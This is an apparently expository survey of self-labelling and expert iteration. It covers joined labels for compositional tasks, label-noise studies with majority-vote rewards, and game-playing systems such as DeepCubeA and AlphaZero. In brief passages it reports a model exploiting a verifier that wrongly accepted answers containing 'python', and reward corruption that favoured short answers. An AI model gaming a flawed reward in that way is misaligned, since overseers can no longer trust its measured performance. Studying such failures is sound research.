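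They used the same three tasks as in their tests of direct self-labelling. In the grid task, the rule joins the routes through single rooms by inserting the corridor moves between them. For addition, it writes the block sums side by side. For the longest run of equal symbols in a string, it picks the longer of the runs found in the two halves.

| Task | Seed data | Test range | Direct self-labelling | Joined labels |
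|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid routes | 1 room | 2–13 rooms | 0% | 80.9% |
| Addition | 3–7 digits | 8–23 digits | 0% | 93.7% |
| Longest run | 6–10 symbols | 11–83 symbols | 75.9% | 97.6% |

The percentages are average accuracies after the last round, with the model answering directly. The addition and longest-run results for joined labels use a filter.

### A bound on the error of a joined label

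Shin and colleagues define two error rates among the labels that pass the filter. The component error $\epsilon$ is the share of labels with at least one wrong part. The composition error $\xi$ is the share for which the rule would give a wrong answer even if every part were right.

If every part is right, the label is exactly what the rule produces from correct parts. A label can therefore be wrong only if some part is wrong or the rule fails on correct parts, and so

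$$\rho \le \epsilon + \xi.$$

This doesn't require the errors to be independent. The true rate can be lower than the sum, because one label may have both faults, and occasionally a wrong part cancels a fault in the rule. By the same reasoning, $\rho$ is at least $\xi - \epsilon$, so a bad rule gives bad labels even when the parts are good.

Joined labels are more accurate than direct ones whenever $\epsilon + \xi$ is below the model's direct error on the same problems. This condition is easy to meet when the model can't solve the whole problem at all. In the first round of the grid task, 0.9% of the joined labels had a wrong part and the rule never failed, while every direct label was wrong.

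### Small errors in many parts

The grid task also shows how errors in the parts add up. With two rooms, 0.9% of the routes were wrong, or about 0.45% per room. If that rate stays the same and the errors rarely coincide, about 5.9% of routes through 13 rooms should be wrong. The measured figure in round 12 was 6.2%, so the error rate had risen by about half a percentage point a round over eleven steps. This growth was additive, with no sign that training on earlier mistakes made the parts less reliable.

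A weaker starting model ends up much less accurate. Shin and colleagues stopped the initial training at different points and ran the same twelve rounds from each. A model that solved 99.4% of single rooms ended with an average accuracy of 80.9% on 2 to 13 rooms, while one that solved 79.9% ended at 19.4%. The weaker model's labels were wrong for 38.1% of two-room routes at the start and 77.1% of 13-room routes by the end. Even a model that solved 95% of single rooms got about a third of the 13-room labels wrong.

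If the errors always fell on the same routes, long routes would be no worse than short ones. The quality of the labels therefore depends on both the accuracy on single parts and how much the errors overlap. With many parts, that accuracy has to be very high unless the errors overlap heavily.

### Joins that fail

The corridors make the grid rule valid for every route. The addition rule is wrong whenever a carry crosses from one block into the next, as in the earlier example where 1160 + 2245 came out as 33105. A carry crosses a given boundary in about half of random sums, so with five boundaries the rule gives the correct answer for only about one sum in 32.

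Without a filter, the share of correct labels at the newest lengths fell from 38.0% in the first round to 3.2% in the last. In the first round, 60.9% of all labels were wrong, and the rule alone accounted for 60.8 percentage points of that, so more accurate answers to the parts would hardly have helped. The final model's accuracy averaged 33.5% over 8 to 23 digits and was 11.0% at 23 digits.

With the filter for overflowing blocks, label accuracy stayed above 96% in every round, and the model reached 80.0% accuracy at 23 digits. It also solved test sums with carries across block boundaries, which its own labelling rule would have got wrong. The filter had removed carries from the training data only where two blocks met. Carries inside blocks remained at many different positions, and the model apparently learned a rule from them that also applied at the boundaries.

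### Answers that no part contains

In the longest-run task, joining two strings can create a run longer than any in either string. For example, 01111 and 11200 join into 0111111200, which contains six 1s in a row, but the rule gives four, the longer of the runs in the two halves. The filter removes such cases by rejecting any pair in which the last symbol of the first string equals the first symbol of the second. The remaining labels are nearly all correct, but none of the remaining strings has a run longer than the longest in the seed data, and the model didn't learn to handle longer runs.

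The model therefore never sees a correct example of a longer run. Shin and colleagues tested it on strings in which a run crosses the middle and is longer than any run in either half. Accuracy dropped sharply as the difference in length grew and was close to zero when the crossing run was three symbols longer, with or without the filter. Such runs are rare in random strings, so these failures have little effect on the average accuracy of 97.6%.

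Training does little to correct the fault. If 0.1% of the accepted problems need an answer outside the usual range, a model that never gives such answers loses only 0.1% of its training accuracy. If no accepted problem needs one, the model loses nothing, and more data of the same kind can't help.

### From the labels to the trained model

Good labels do not guarantee a good model. Shin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

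$$\text{new error} \le 2\rho + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}} + \tau,$$

where $N$ is the number of models that training could produce, $n$ is the number of labels, and $\tau$ is how far training falls short of the best possible fit. The theorem assumes that one of the $N$ models is perfect, and it covers only problems that pass the filter.

To see why the label error counts twice, suppose ten of 100 labels are wrong. A perfect model disagrees with those ten. A model that reproduces all ten wrong labels and misses ten correct ones also disagrees with ten, so it fits the labels equally well, but it gets 20 problems wrong. No model that fits the labels this well can do worse, because it can be wrong on at most the ten mislabelled problems and ten others.

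The guarantee of improvement therefore holds only if the joined labels have less than half the current model's error rate on the same problems, with some allowance for limited data. If a problem has two parts, each wrong with probability $e$, the label error can reach $2e$ and the new model's error $4e$, so $a$ is 4 in the worst case. Label errors in the grid task grew far more slowly.

The grid model had more trouble learning from its labels. In the last round, 93.8% of the labels for 13-room routes were correct, but the trained model solved only 47.0% of the 13-room test routes. Part of the difference may arise because Shin and colleagues kept the test rooms out of the joined training data. The seed model, without any self-labelling rounds, solved 76.5% of the same routes when they gave it one room at a time and joined its answers.

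For addition, however, the trained model does better than splitting at test time. It solves 93.7% of sums with 8 to 23 digits, while splitting solves only 23.2% because it still fails on carries between blocks. A model trained on joined labels can outperform the procedure that made them, provided that a filter removes the procedure's mistakes and the model can still learn the general rule from the remaining examples.

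### Shell commands and questions in several steps

Shin and colleagues also tested the method on pretrained language models. In one experiment, a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters learned 119 short commands for processing text in Bash, a language for controlling computers. It then had to combine them into pipelines, where each command's output is the next command's input. For "output the first 5 lines, then sort them in descending order", the joined label is `head -5 | sort -r`.

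Three rounds added pipelines of two, three and four commands. The share of correct joined labels fell from 90.6% to 83.6% and then 80.6%, partly because later rounds used the model's own multi-command answers as parts. The share of correct direct labels fell from 7.9% to 0.5%. After training on joined labels, the model solved 83–94% of pipelines with two to six commands, including lengths it had never trained on. After training on direct labels, it never solved more than 11%.

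The direct method was at a disadvantage here because the seed model had learned only single commands and answered about 70% of multi-step instructions with just one command. A single round of joined labels mostly taught it to write the right number of commands. Later rounds taught it more than that, raising accuracy on six-command pipelines by 21 percentage points between the first and third rounds.

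Gaps in the training data also lowered accuracy here. Thirty of the commands appeared in training only on their own. Accuracy averaged 88% for pipelines with none of these commands, 73% for pipelines with one, and 46% for pipelines made up entirely of them. The model could still write these commands correctly when asked for one at a time.

The other experiment used MuSiQue, a set of questions that take two to four steps to answer from accompanying passages. For example, to find the year the issuer of the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died, the model first has to identify George III and then find that he died in 1820. In the first round, 45% of the joined labels were correct for a model with 2 billion parameters, compared with 29% of the direct labels. For a model with 9 billion parameters, the figures were 65% and 53%. After three rounds, the models trained on joined labels were 11 to 17 percentage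 points more accurate than those trained on direct labels.

A wrong answer to one part made the final label wrong less often in MuSiQue than in the other tasks. For four-step questions, 37% of the larger model's labels were correct even though at least one intermediate answer differed from the reference. Some of those intermediate answers may have been correct but worded differently, since alternative wordings were accepted only for final answers. But the last step also gives the model the original question and all the passages, so it can recover from an earlier mistake, which it can't do when a fixed rule joins the answers.

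### Joined labels as a start for reinforcement learning

Labels with many errors can still be useful if a later stage of training checks the answers. Reinforcement learning can't get started if the model never finds a correct answer. When Shin and colleagues asked a small model to apply five operations in a row to a string of letters, it generated 80 million tokens without producing one correct answer.

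They then trained the same seed model briefly on 512 joined labels, of which 77.0% were correct. This raised its accuracy from zero to 11.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 19.2% with half as many generated tokens. The benefit was smaller for Python programs made from three functions, where reinforcement learning could make progress on its own. With the brief training first, accuracy reached 55.6% on half the budget, compared with 54.3% on the full budget without it. The seed model did much better on both tasks when it could solve the steps separately, scoring 77.3% and 92.2%.

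### Who supplies the split

No model in these experiments had to work out how to split a problem. Researchers supplied the rules for the grid, addition and string tasks, the MuSiQue questions came with annotated steps, and Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written program. That team expects people to be able to split many realistic tasks, because ten copies of the model working together only have to do slightly better than one for their answer to be a useful label.

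But a split that is better on average can still produce systematic errors. Writing block sums side by side gave many correct labels for sums the model couldn't solve, yet training on them still broke down after early gains. Shin and colleagues could repair the rule because they knew exactly when carries make it fail. Someone who splits a question such as whether a computer network is secure may not know which interactions between the parts the split leaves out.

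## Which label errors cancel out and which add up

A wrong label does more damage when it resembles other wrong labels. A model trained on thousands of sums with dropped carries learns to drop carries, but it can't learn a rule from wrong answers that have nothing in common. Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels show how large the difference is, and measurements of single training steps help explain it.

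### Corrupted labels in reversed addition

Lee and colleagues first looked at the mistakes their reversed-addition model made on its own. The model either dropped a digit or wrote a wrong one, usually off by 1. Most mistakes fell near the end of the answer, where this format puts the most significant digits.

They then corrupted some of the model's labels at the end of round 5 or round 20, in one of four ways:

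- Uniform noise replaced the label with a random number of the same length.
- Perturbation moved the last three digits up or down by 1 at random.
- Digit dropping removed one to three of the last three digits.
- Combined noise changed digits and then dropped some.

Self-labelling continued for five more rounds. Enough corruption caused accuracy at the next difficulty level to crash. Noise that imitated the model's own mistakes did more harm than uniform noise, even though a random number is usually much further from the correct answer.

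The model tolerated more noise at round 20 than at round 5. Lee and colleagues don't isolate the reason, but by round 20 the model could already handle numbers well beyond its training lengths. The corrupted labels' share of the training data also falls faster when the noise is added at round 20. In both cases they supply half of the examples in the next round, but one round later their share is about 8% for noise added at round 5 and about 2% for noise added at round 20.

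In a separate test, the researchers trained a model that had labelled sums of up to 18 digits on 19-digit sums, with a share of the correct answers replaced by random numbers. The model still performed well with 80% of the answers replaced. At a typical position, the correct digit appears in about 28% of those labels and each other digit in about 8%, so the correct digit is still the best guess. If instead the digit at one position were one too high in 60% of the labels, the wrong digit would be the best guess there.

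The model's own wrong labels did more harm than random wrong labels when the two data sets had the same size and similar accuracy. Testing with random label errors therefore underestimates the risk of self-labelling.

Models can also tolerate random label errors on tasks other than addition. *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (2025) describes an experiment by Rolnick and colleagues in which image classifiers stayed above 90% accuracy with 100 times as many noisy labels as original ones. The random labels pulled the model in different directions, so their effects largely cancelled within each training step. For a classifier that chooses among options for a message, *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) estimates that 3.5% random label errors lower accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while the same share of errors between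 easily confused labels lowers it by 1.3 points.

### Mistakes the model remembers

Later rounds of training can reinforce old mistakes. After further rounds, Lee and colleagues retested a model on the 19-digit sums it had mislabelled. Its accuracy on those sums had fallen because it kept training on the same wrong answers. Yet models often went on to solve longer sums, because they had memorised the wrong answers as exceptions without learning a wrong rule from them.

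The number of different wrong labels a model sees also matters. Lee and colleagues trained ten models on sums of up to 10 digits and had each label between 10,000 and 1 million 11-digit sums. They kept the number of 11-digit training examples constant, so the models saw the smaller sets more often. For models that were less than 98% accurate on 11-digit sums, more labels meant lower accuracy on both 11 and 12 digits. The more accurate models showed no clear pattern.

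A model that is 95% accurate produces about 500 wrong labels in 10,000 and 50,000 in a million. The error rate is the same, but a model can memorise 500 exceptions more easily than 50,000. Lee and colleagues suggest that a greater variety of wrong examples biases the model more. Adding unlabelled examples may therefore do harm when a model's own labels have patterned errors, whereas it only helped in the bounds for drifting data.

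### How a wrong label affects one training step

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) studies label errors in reinforcement learning. In the main experiment, a language model writes 16 answers to each of 256 mathematics questions. The label for each question is either the correct answer or the majority vote of the 16. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

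Each training step makes a small change, called an update, to all the model's adjustable numbers. An update has a size and a direction. Wilson and colleagues computed one update from majority labels and another from correct labels, using the same set of answers for both, so any difference between the updates comes from the labels.

They found that a wrong label has little effect on the question it belongs to. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output for that question, and the other questions caused the rest. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the model they trained, the majority was wrong on 76 questions for which the correct labels gave a usable signal. The majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these questions.

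Training on majority-vote labels can therefore improve a model even on questions where the majority answer is initially wrong. Wilson and colleagues tested the model on 134 hard problems that it didn't train on. After 20 training steps, the majority answer had become correct on 13 of the 66 problems where it was initially wrong, and had become wrong on only 3 of the other 68.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

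Let $G_{\text{true}}$ be the update from correct labels and $G_{\text{maj}}$ the update from majority labels. Wilson and colleagues split the latter into two parts:

$$G_{\text{maj}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp.$$

Shrinkage, $\beta$, is the fraction of the correct update lost by using the majority labels. Misdirection is the vector $E_\perp$, which is perpendicular to the correct update. Its size relative to the correct update is $R_\perp = \|E_\perp\| / \|G_{\text{true}}\|$.

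Shrinkage mostly slows learning, as a smaller step size would. If each reward is flipped independently with probability 20%, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so the difference between them falls from 1 to 0.6. The average update is 60% as long as it would be without flips and points in the same direction. In general, flips with probability $\varepsilon$ below one half multiply the average update by $1 - 2\varepsilon$.

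Misdirection makes the model learn something else. For the majority labels, $R_\perp$ was 0.43 at the start of training and rose to 0.62 at step 10, which Wilson and colleagues could not explain. By step 20 it had fallen to 0.24, and the two updates were only 14 degrees apart.

### Why shared errors keep pace with the signal

Suppose each question moves the model 1 unit north, the correct direction, and its label error adds 5 units east or west at random. The squared length of the combined error is the sum of the squared lengths of the individual errors, plus a term for each pair. If the errors are independent and equally likely to point east or west, the pair terms average to zero. The errors of $B$ questions therefore have a typical combined length of $\sqrt{25B} = 5\sqrt{B}$, while the movement north adds up to $B$. After 25 questions, the model has moved 25 units north and about 25 sideways,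 but after 2,500 questions it has moved 2,500 north and only about 250 sideways.

Now suppose each error is only half a unit long but always points east. With 25 questions the model moves 12.5 units east, and with 2,500 it moves 1,250. The error is half as large as the signal in every batch, so a larger batch doesn't help.

Wilson and colleagues' proposition covers the cases in between. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of questions with a wrong label, and let $s_g$ and $s_e$ be the typical lengths of one question's correct contribution and of its sideways error. The coherence $\rho$ is the average alignment between the arrows of different questions. It is 0 if the arrows have no direction in common and 1 if they are identical. With $\rho_g$ for the correct contributions and $\rho_e$ for the errors,

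$$R_\perp = \frac{s_e}{s_g}\,\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon\,(1 - \rho_e + \varepsilon B \rho_e)}{1 - \rho_g + B\rho_g}}.$$

Misdirection vanishes in large batches when $\rho_e$ is zero, even if most labels are wrong. When $\rho_e$ is positive, it levels off at $\varepsilon\,(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$.

For example, suppose half the labels are wrong, errors and correct contributions are equally long, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02. With independent errors, $R_\perp$ is 0.29 for 256 questions and 0.10 for 2,560. If the errors are as coherent as the signal, $R_\perp$ is 0.54 for 256 questions and 0.50 for 2,560.

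The measured errors were close to the independent case. For Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the correct contributions had a coherence of 0.022 on questions with a correct majority and 0.007 on the rest. The majority-vote errors had a coherence of at most 0.0004, about the same as random rewards.

### Equal error rates, different directions

Comparing updates is harder than it sounds, because even two sets of correct labels give different updates if the questions differ. The cosine of the angle between such updates, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle, ranged from 0.37 to 0.84 across the five models that Wilson and colleagues measured. They correct for this with

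$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}},$$

where each letter is a cosine between updates from two separate halves of the questions. $X$ compares majority labels with correct labels, $Y$ compares correct labels with correct labels, and $Z$ compares majority labels with majority labels. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, $0.834/\sqrt{0.842 \times 0.831}$ is about 1.00. The result was between 0.99 and 1.02 for all five models, and sampling error can push it slightly above 1.

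They then corrupted the correct rewards of Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways. The first flipped rewards at random. The second flipped the same share by a rule that marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as correct.

| Share of rewards flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, common length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
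| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The length rule favours shorter answers on every question, so its errors all push the model the same way. At 30%, the update points slightly away from the correct one. Dropped carries should have a similar effect, since every wrong label pushes the model toward the same change in the procedure.

Errors within a single question can be correlated without causing this problem. In tests of program writing with 10% noise, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports a peak score of 0.891 when all the verdicts on a question flipped together and 0.864 when they flipped separately for each answer, compared with 0.900 without noise. Only a few runs support the comparison, but flipping all the verdicts on one question reverses only that question's contribution, which other questions can outweigh.

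A shared error also has to occur consistently enough for the model to learn to exploit it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Training collapsed when the checker always made this mistake. When the checker made it 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% training was close to normal. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), also concludes that the structure of checking errors matters more than their rate.

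### From one update to a whole run

Correct labels produced a better model than majority labels, although the two kinds of label give updates that point in nearly the same direction. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once with each kind of label. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, had risen from 0.747 to 0.772 with majority labels and to 0.845 with correct ones. The gains in single-answer accuracy were much closer, at 23.7 percentage points with majority labels and 26.2 with correct ones. Doubling the batch did not close the gap on the hardest problems at step 10, so errors in the direction of single updates are probably not the main cause.

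Errors may also add up from one step to the next. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors of different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for the correct updates. The sum of the errors grew as the number of steps to the power 0.594, slightly faster than a random walk with steps of the same sizes, which had an exponent of 0.540.

If the alignment stayed at 0.030, the shared part of the error would overtake the random part after about 33 steps. The run lasted only 26 steps, too few to show what happens after that, and longer runs with majority labels sometimes collapse. Wilson and colleagues also trained only one model, from a family that can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

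When Wu and colleagues tested repeated self-training with moderately noisy starting labels, the test error fell from 47.7% to 43.6% in two rounds and then rose to 45.0%. Their theory predicts this pattern of a fall followed by a rise.

### Why self-made errors hurt in one study and not the other

Both studies find that patterned errors do more harm than random ones. They seem to disagree about the errors a model makes by itself. Lee and colleagues found these errors worse than random noise, while Wilson and colleagues found them about as incoherent as random noise. No experiment isolates the cause of this difference, but the set-ups differ in three relevant ways.

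Every sum uses the same short procedure, so one fault can affect a large share of the problems. But a model can go wrong in many unrelated ways on a varied collection of mathematics questions.

The training methods also differ. Lee and colleagues' model learns to copy its labels, including the wrong ones. In reinforcement learning, a wrong label matters only if some sampled answers match it. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) explains this for speech recognition. If the label contains a wrong word that no sampled transcript contains, all the transcripts lose the same amount of reward, and subtracting the group's average reward cancels this penalty. This helps when another model wrote the labels, but not with majority labels, because a wrong majority answer is by definition one that the model gives often. Errors in majority labels have to cancel across questions instead.

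Lee and colleagues reuse old labels in every later round, while Wilson and colleagues compute new ones at each step. Wilson and colleagues also tested old labels by relabelling the step-20 answers with the untrained model's majority answers. These old labels were correct for 33% of the questions, compared with 35% for current labels, but they produced only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98%.

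Fixed labels can do harm in reinforcement learning too. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used a model's wrong answers as permanent labels and trained the same model on them for three passes. When 10% of the labels were wrong, overall accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 percentage points lower than with clean labels, and when all were wrong, it was 9.8 points lower. The model earned far more reward from its own wrong answers than from correct labels, because it already tended to give those answers. When every label was a random number, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. Random errors can cancel out, but here there were no correct labels left for the model to learn from.

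The easy-to-hard loop usually keeps its labels fixed and trains the model to copy them, so the results of Lee and colleagues are the better guide to it. The results of Wilson and colleagues suggest that it might help to relabel old problems with the current model and to make the problems in each round more varied.

### What harder problems could change

Lee and colleagues raised the difficulty after corrupting labels, but they added the artificial errors only once. A real fault can recur in every round, so the loop may tolerate less of it than their tests suggest. Wilson and colleagues drew all their training questions from one collection and did not raise the difficulty. Neither group measured whether errors at one difficulty level push the model in the same direction as errors at the next. Dropped carries would push it in the same direction, because the faulty procedure is the same at every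 length.

Harder problems also weaken the correct signal. Wilson and colleagues left 92 of the 256 questions out of their main comparison because all 16 answers were correct or all were wrong. Correct labels give no update on such questions, but majority voting still rewards the most common answer when all 16 are wrong and they differ. Including the omitted questions raised $R_\perp$ from 0.43 to 0.75. The corrected cosine stayed near 1, at 0.985, so these extra errors mostly lacked a common direction too. However, harder levels would have more questions with no correct answer among the 16, and the loop would need larger batches to average out the same amount of error.

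Some indirect evidence suggests that errors become less uniform as tasks get harder. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that on tasks requiring longer reasoning, more of a model's error came from inconsistency between attempts and less from a constant bias. However, the paper measured variation on the same question, while cancellation depends on what errors on different questions have in common. For example, a model that drops a different digit on each attempt is inconsistent, but its answers are always too short, so its errors still share a direction.

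## Expert iteration in games with exact rules

The rules of a game determine exactly which moves are legal and who has won, but the value of a position before the end has to be worked out or estimated. Games are therefore a good test of how far exact final results can correct a model's estimates of earlier positions.

### Endgame tables

Chess programmers can label some positions without error by working backwards from the end of the game. An endgame table gives the result under perfect play of every position with only a few pieces left. The computation starts from positions in which one side is checkmated. A position is won in one move if some legal move leads to one of these. A position is lost in two if every legal move gives the opponent a win in one. The program continues until it finds no new wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws.

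This is an easy-to-hard loop in which difficulty is the number of moves to checkmate. An exact rule derives each label from earlier labels, so $e_0$ and $b$ are both zero and the error stays at zero in every round. But if a bug recorded one lost position as won, every position whose result depends on it would also get a wrong label.

The size of the game limits the method. Complete tables cover positions with up to seven pieces, while chess as a whole has about $10^{47}$ positions, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). A neural network can evaluate positions that no table could hold, but its evaluations contain errors, which carry over into any labels based on them.

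### Outward from the solved cube

Rubik's cube has $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ arrangements and one solved state, which random turns practically never reach. McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues (2018), in *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge*, therefore scrambled a solved cube to get their training problems, and called the method autodidactic iteration. The successor system, DeepCubeA, has the simpler labels. Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2019), in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search*, trained a network $J$ to estimate how many quarter turns a cube is from the solution. The label for a cube $s$ is

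$$1 + \min_{s'} J(s'),$$

where $s'$ runs over the twelve cubes that are one turn away, and $J$ is fixed at zero for the solved cube.

Only the solved cube's label of 0 and the effect of each turn are exact. A cube one turn from the solution gets the correct label, 1. A cube two turns away gets 1 plus the network's estimate for a neighbour, so if that estimate is 1.3, the label is 2.3 instead of 2. If training ends with every estimate within 0.1 of its label, each turn adds at most 0.1 to the error (the additive case, $a = 1$), and the estimate for the most distant cubes, 26 turns away, is off by at most 2.6.

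Reaching that state is hard because the labels change whenever the network does. McAleer and colleagues found that training sometimes diverged or settled on a useless solution. They fixed this by weighting each cube by 1 divided by its number of scrambling turns, so that cubes near the solved cube, whose label is exactly zero, counted most. Agostinelli and colleagues took the labels from a frozen copy of the network and replaced the copy only after the training error fell below a threshold. When they replaced it at every step, progress stalled and training sometimes became unstable.

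The training cubes were scrambled with between 1 and 30 turns, mixed together from the start. The network still learned the cubes closest to solved first, since correct distances can only spread outward from the solved state. Combined with a search, it solved all 1,000 test cubes and found a shortest solution for 60.3% of them. Nearly all the other solutions were two turns longer than the shortest.

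To measure the effect of self-made labels, Agostinelli and colleagues also trained the same network on exact distances from a hand-built solver. The exact labels gave better distance estimates for cubes with 20 or more scrambling turns. But with a simple greedy search, the network trained on exact labels was worse at solving cubes with fewer turns, perhaps because it overestimated short distances. Self-made labels did little harm here, but the puzzle is a favourable case because it has no opponent, every turn has a known effect, and anyone can check a solution by carrying it out.

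### A search that teaches the network

Expert iteration adds a stronger improvement step. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced it for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges with a chain of stones. A slow tree search, the expert, works out good moves. A fast neural network, the apprentice, learns to predict them. Each round has four steps:

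1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position, using 10,000 simulated continuations.
3. A new apprentice trains on the expert's move choices.
4. The new apprentice guides the next expert's search towards promising moves.

In each round, the apprentice can improve by at most the expert's lead over it. How much of that lead it gains depends on how accurately it imitates the expert.

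In Hex, an apprentice network trained on 400,000 moves chosen by a plain search with no network won 87 of 162 games against that search without looking ahead. A search guided by this apprentice then beat the plain search in 97% of games. Doubling the plain search's simulations would have raised its win rate against the original version to only 56%. Later apprentices, playing without search, comfortably beat the search-based experts from earlier in training.

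The form of the label mattered as well. Anthony and colleagues compared labels that name only the chosen move with labels that record how often the search tried each move. Networks trained on the two kinds of label failed to predict the expert's move about equally often, in 47.0% and 47.7% of positions respectively. Yet the second network was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win roughly 57% of games against the first. When two moves are almost equally good, the second kind of label splits its weight between them, so confusing them is penalized only slightly in training, and it does little harm in play. A label error rate that counts every mismatch equally would not show this difference.

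The final program won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both used 10,000 simulations a move. Anthony and colleagues saw no sign of instability. They attribute the stability to the search, which covers several replies to each move and so keeps the apprentice from adapting too closely to its current opponent.

### AlphaZero's labels

DeepMind's AlphaZero uses the same alternation for chess, shogi and Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues started from a network with random weights and gave it only the rules. For any position, the network outputs move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and an estimate $v$ of the final result, between −1 and 1.

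To choose a move, the program simulates many continuations. In each one, it favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to high values so far, and that earlier simulations have rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates that position's value, which counts towards the average for every move that led there. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%, but the positions after B keep turning out better. Of 800 simulations, perhaps 600 go through B. The training label for this position then gives B a weight of 75%, and the next network should rate B above A even without search.

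Both players choose their moves in this way until the game ends and the rules give a result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then minimises

$$(z - v)^2 \;-\; \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ holds the search's weights for the moves. The first term pulls the value towards the real result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search. The third, with a constant $c$, keeps the network's adjustable numbers $\theta$ small.

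| Ingredient | Source | Can it be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | Rules | No |
| Result of a finished game | Rules | No |
| That result as a label for an earlier position | One game between fallible players | Yes |
| Value of a position inside the search | Network | Yes, unless the game ends there |
| Move weights $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ | Search that uses those values | Yes |

Even when every game result is recorded correctly, the average result can be the wrong value for a position. Suppose a position is won with perfect play, but the current players lose from it 70% of the time and never draw. The average label is then −0.4, although the correct value is +1, because the results depend on how well the current players play. If later players learn to win from there, new games correct the value, provided that games keep reaching such positions.

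Search can improve on the network that supplies its value estimates, partly because positions near the end of a game are easier to evaluate and the rules determine the result of finished games exactly. When the search reaches a checkmate six moves ahead, it uses that exact result to update the average values of the positions leading to it. An endgame table also works backwards from exact results, but search mixes them with estimates.

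AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program of the time, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In 100 games against Stockfish, it won 28 and drew 72. It also beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws, and the earlier Go program AlphaGo Zero by 60 wins to 40.

### An opponent that keeps pace

Self-play also raises the difficulty automatically, whereas Lee and colleagues had to set the number of digits themselves. A game against a far stronger or far weaker player teaches little, because the result is nearly always the same. When one network plays both sides, the opponent is always equally strong. At first, crude blunders decide games, and the network learns from the results which blunders lose. Once it stops making them, subtler mistakes decide games.

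To guard against getting worse, AlphaGo Zero used a new network to generate training games only if it had won 55% of its test games against the best network so far. Silver and colleagues dropped this test for AlphaZero, which always generates games with its latest network, and Anthony and colleagues also found it unnecessary in Hex. Even when the test is used, it can only expose weaknesses that the earlier network can exploit.

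### How value errors spread in policy iteration

A policy is a rule for choosing moves. Policy iteration, a classical method, estimates how well the current policy does from every position, switches to the moves that look best according to those estimates, and repeats. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes expert iteration as an approximate form of policy iteration that looks several moves ahead instead of one.

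The standard bound covers a single decision-maker who collects rewards over time and multiplies each later reward by a further factor $\gamma$, which is below 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the estimated value of any position, and let the loss be how far the policy falls short of the best one from its worst starting position. One round then gives

$$\text{new loss} \;\le\; \gamma \times \text{old loss} \;+\; \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon.$$

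This is the earlier recursion with $a = \gamma$, so the loss settles at no more than $b/(1-a)$, which is

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon.$$

The factor of 2 appears because the estimate may be $\varepsilon$ too high for a bad move and $\varepsilon$ too low for a good one. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from repeating the mistake at every later move, and the other comes from losses carried over from earlier rounds.

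If rewards are between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, values lie between 0 and 10, and an error of 0.01 in the estimates can reduce the value achieved by up to 1.8. With $\gamma = 0.99$, values can reach 100, but the same error gives a bound of 198, which guarantees nothing because the loss can never exceed 100.

Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, use an example to show that the bound cannot be improved. States 1, 2, 3 and so on form a chain. Moving down the chain gives zero reward, and staying put gives a negative reward in every state except the first. The best policy always moves down. If the estimation errors fall on two particular states in each round, the new policy is right everywhere except in one state, where it stays forever. That state is one step further up the chain each round. With $\gamma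 = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss in return from this mistake grows from 0.18 in state 2 to 1.17 in state 11 and approaches 1.8 further up, even though the estimation errors never grow.

Scherrer and Lesner also found that cycling through all the policies produced so far, instead of using only the latest, removes one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the multiplier falls from 180 to 18. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), each extra level of lookahead search multiplies the value error by $\gamma$, so ten levels at $\gamma = 0.9$ would leave about 35% of it.

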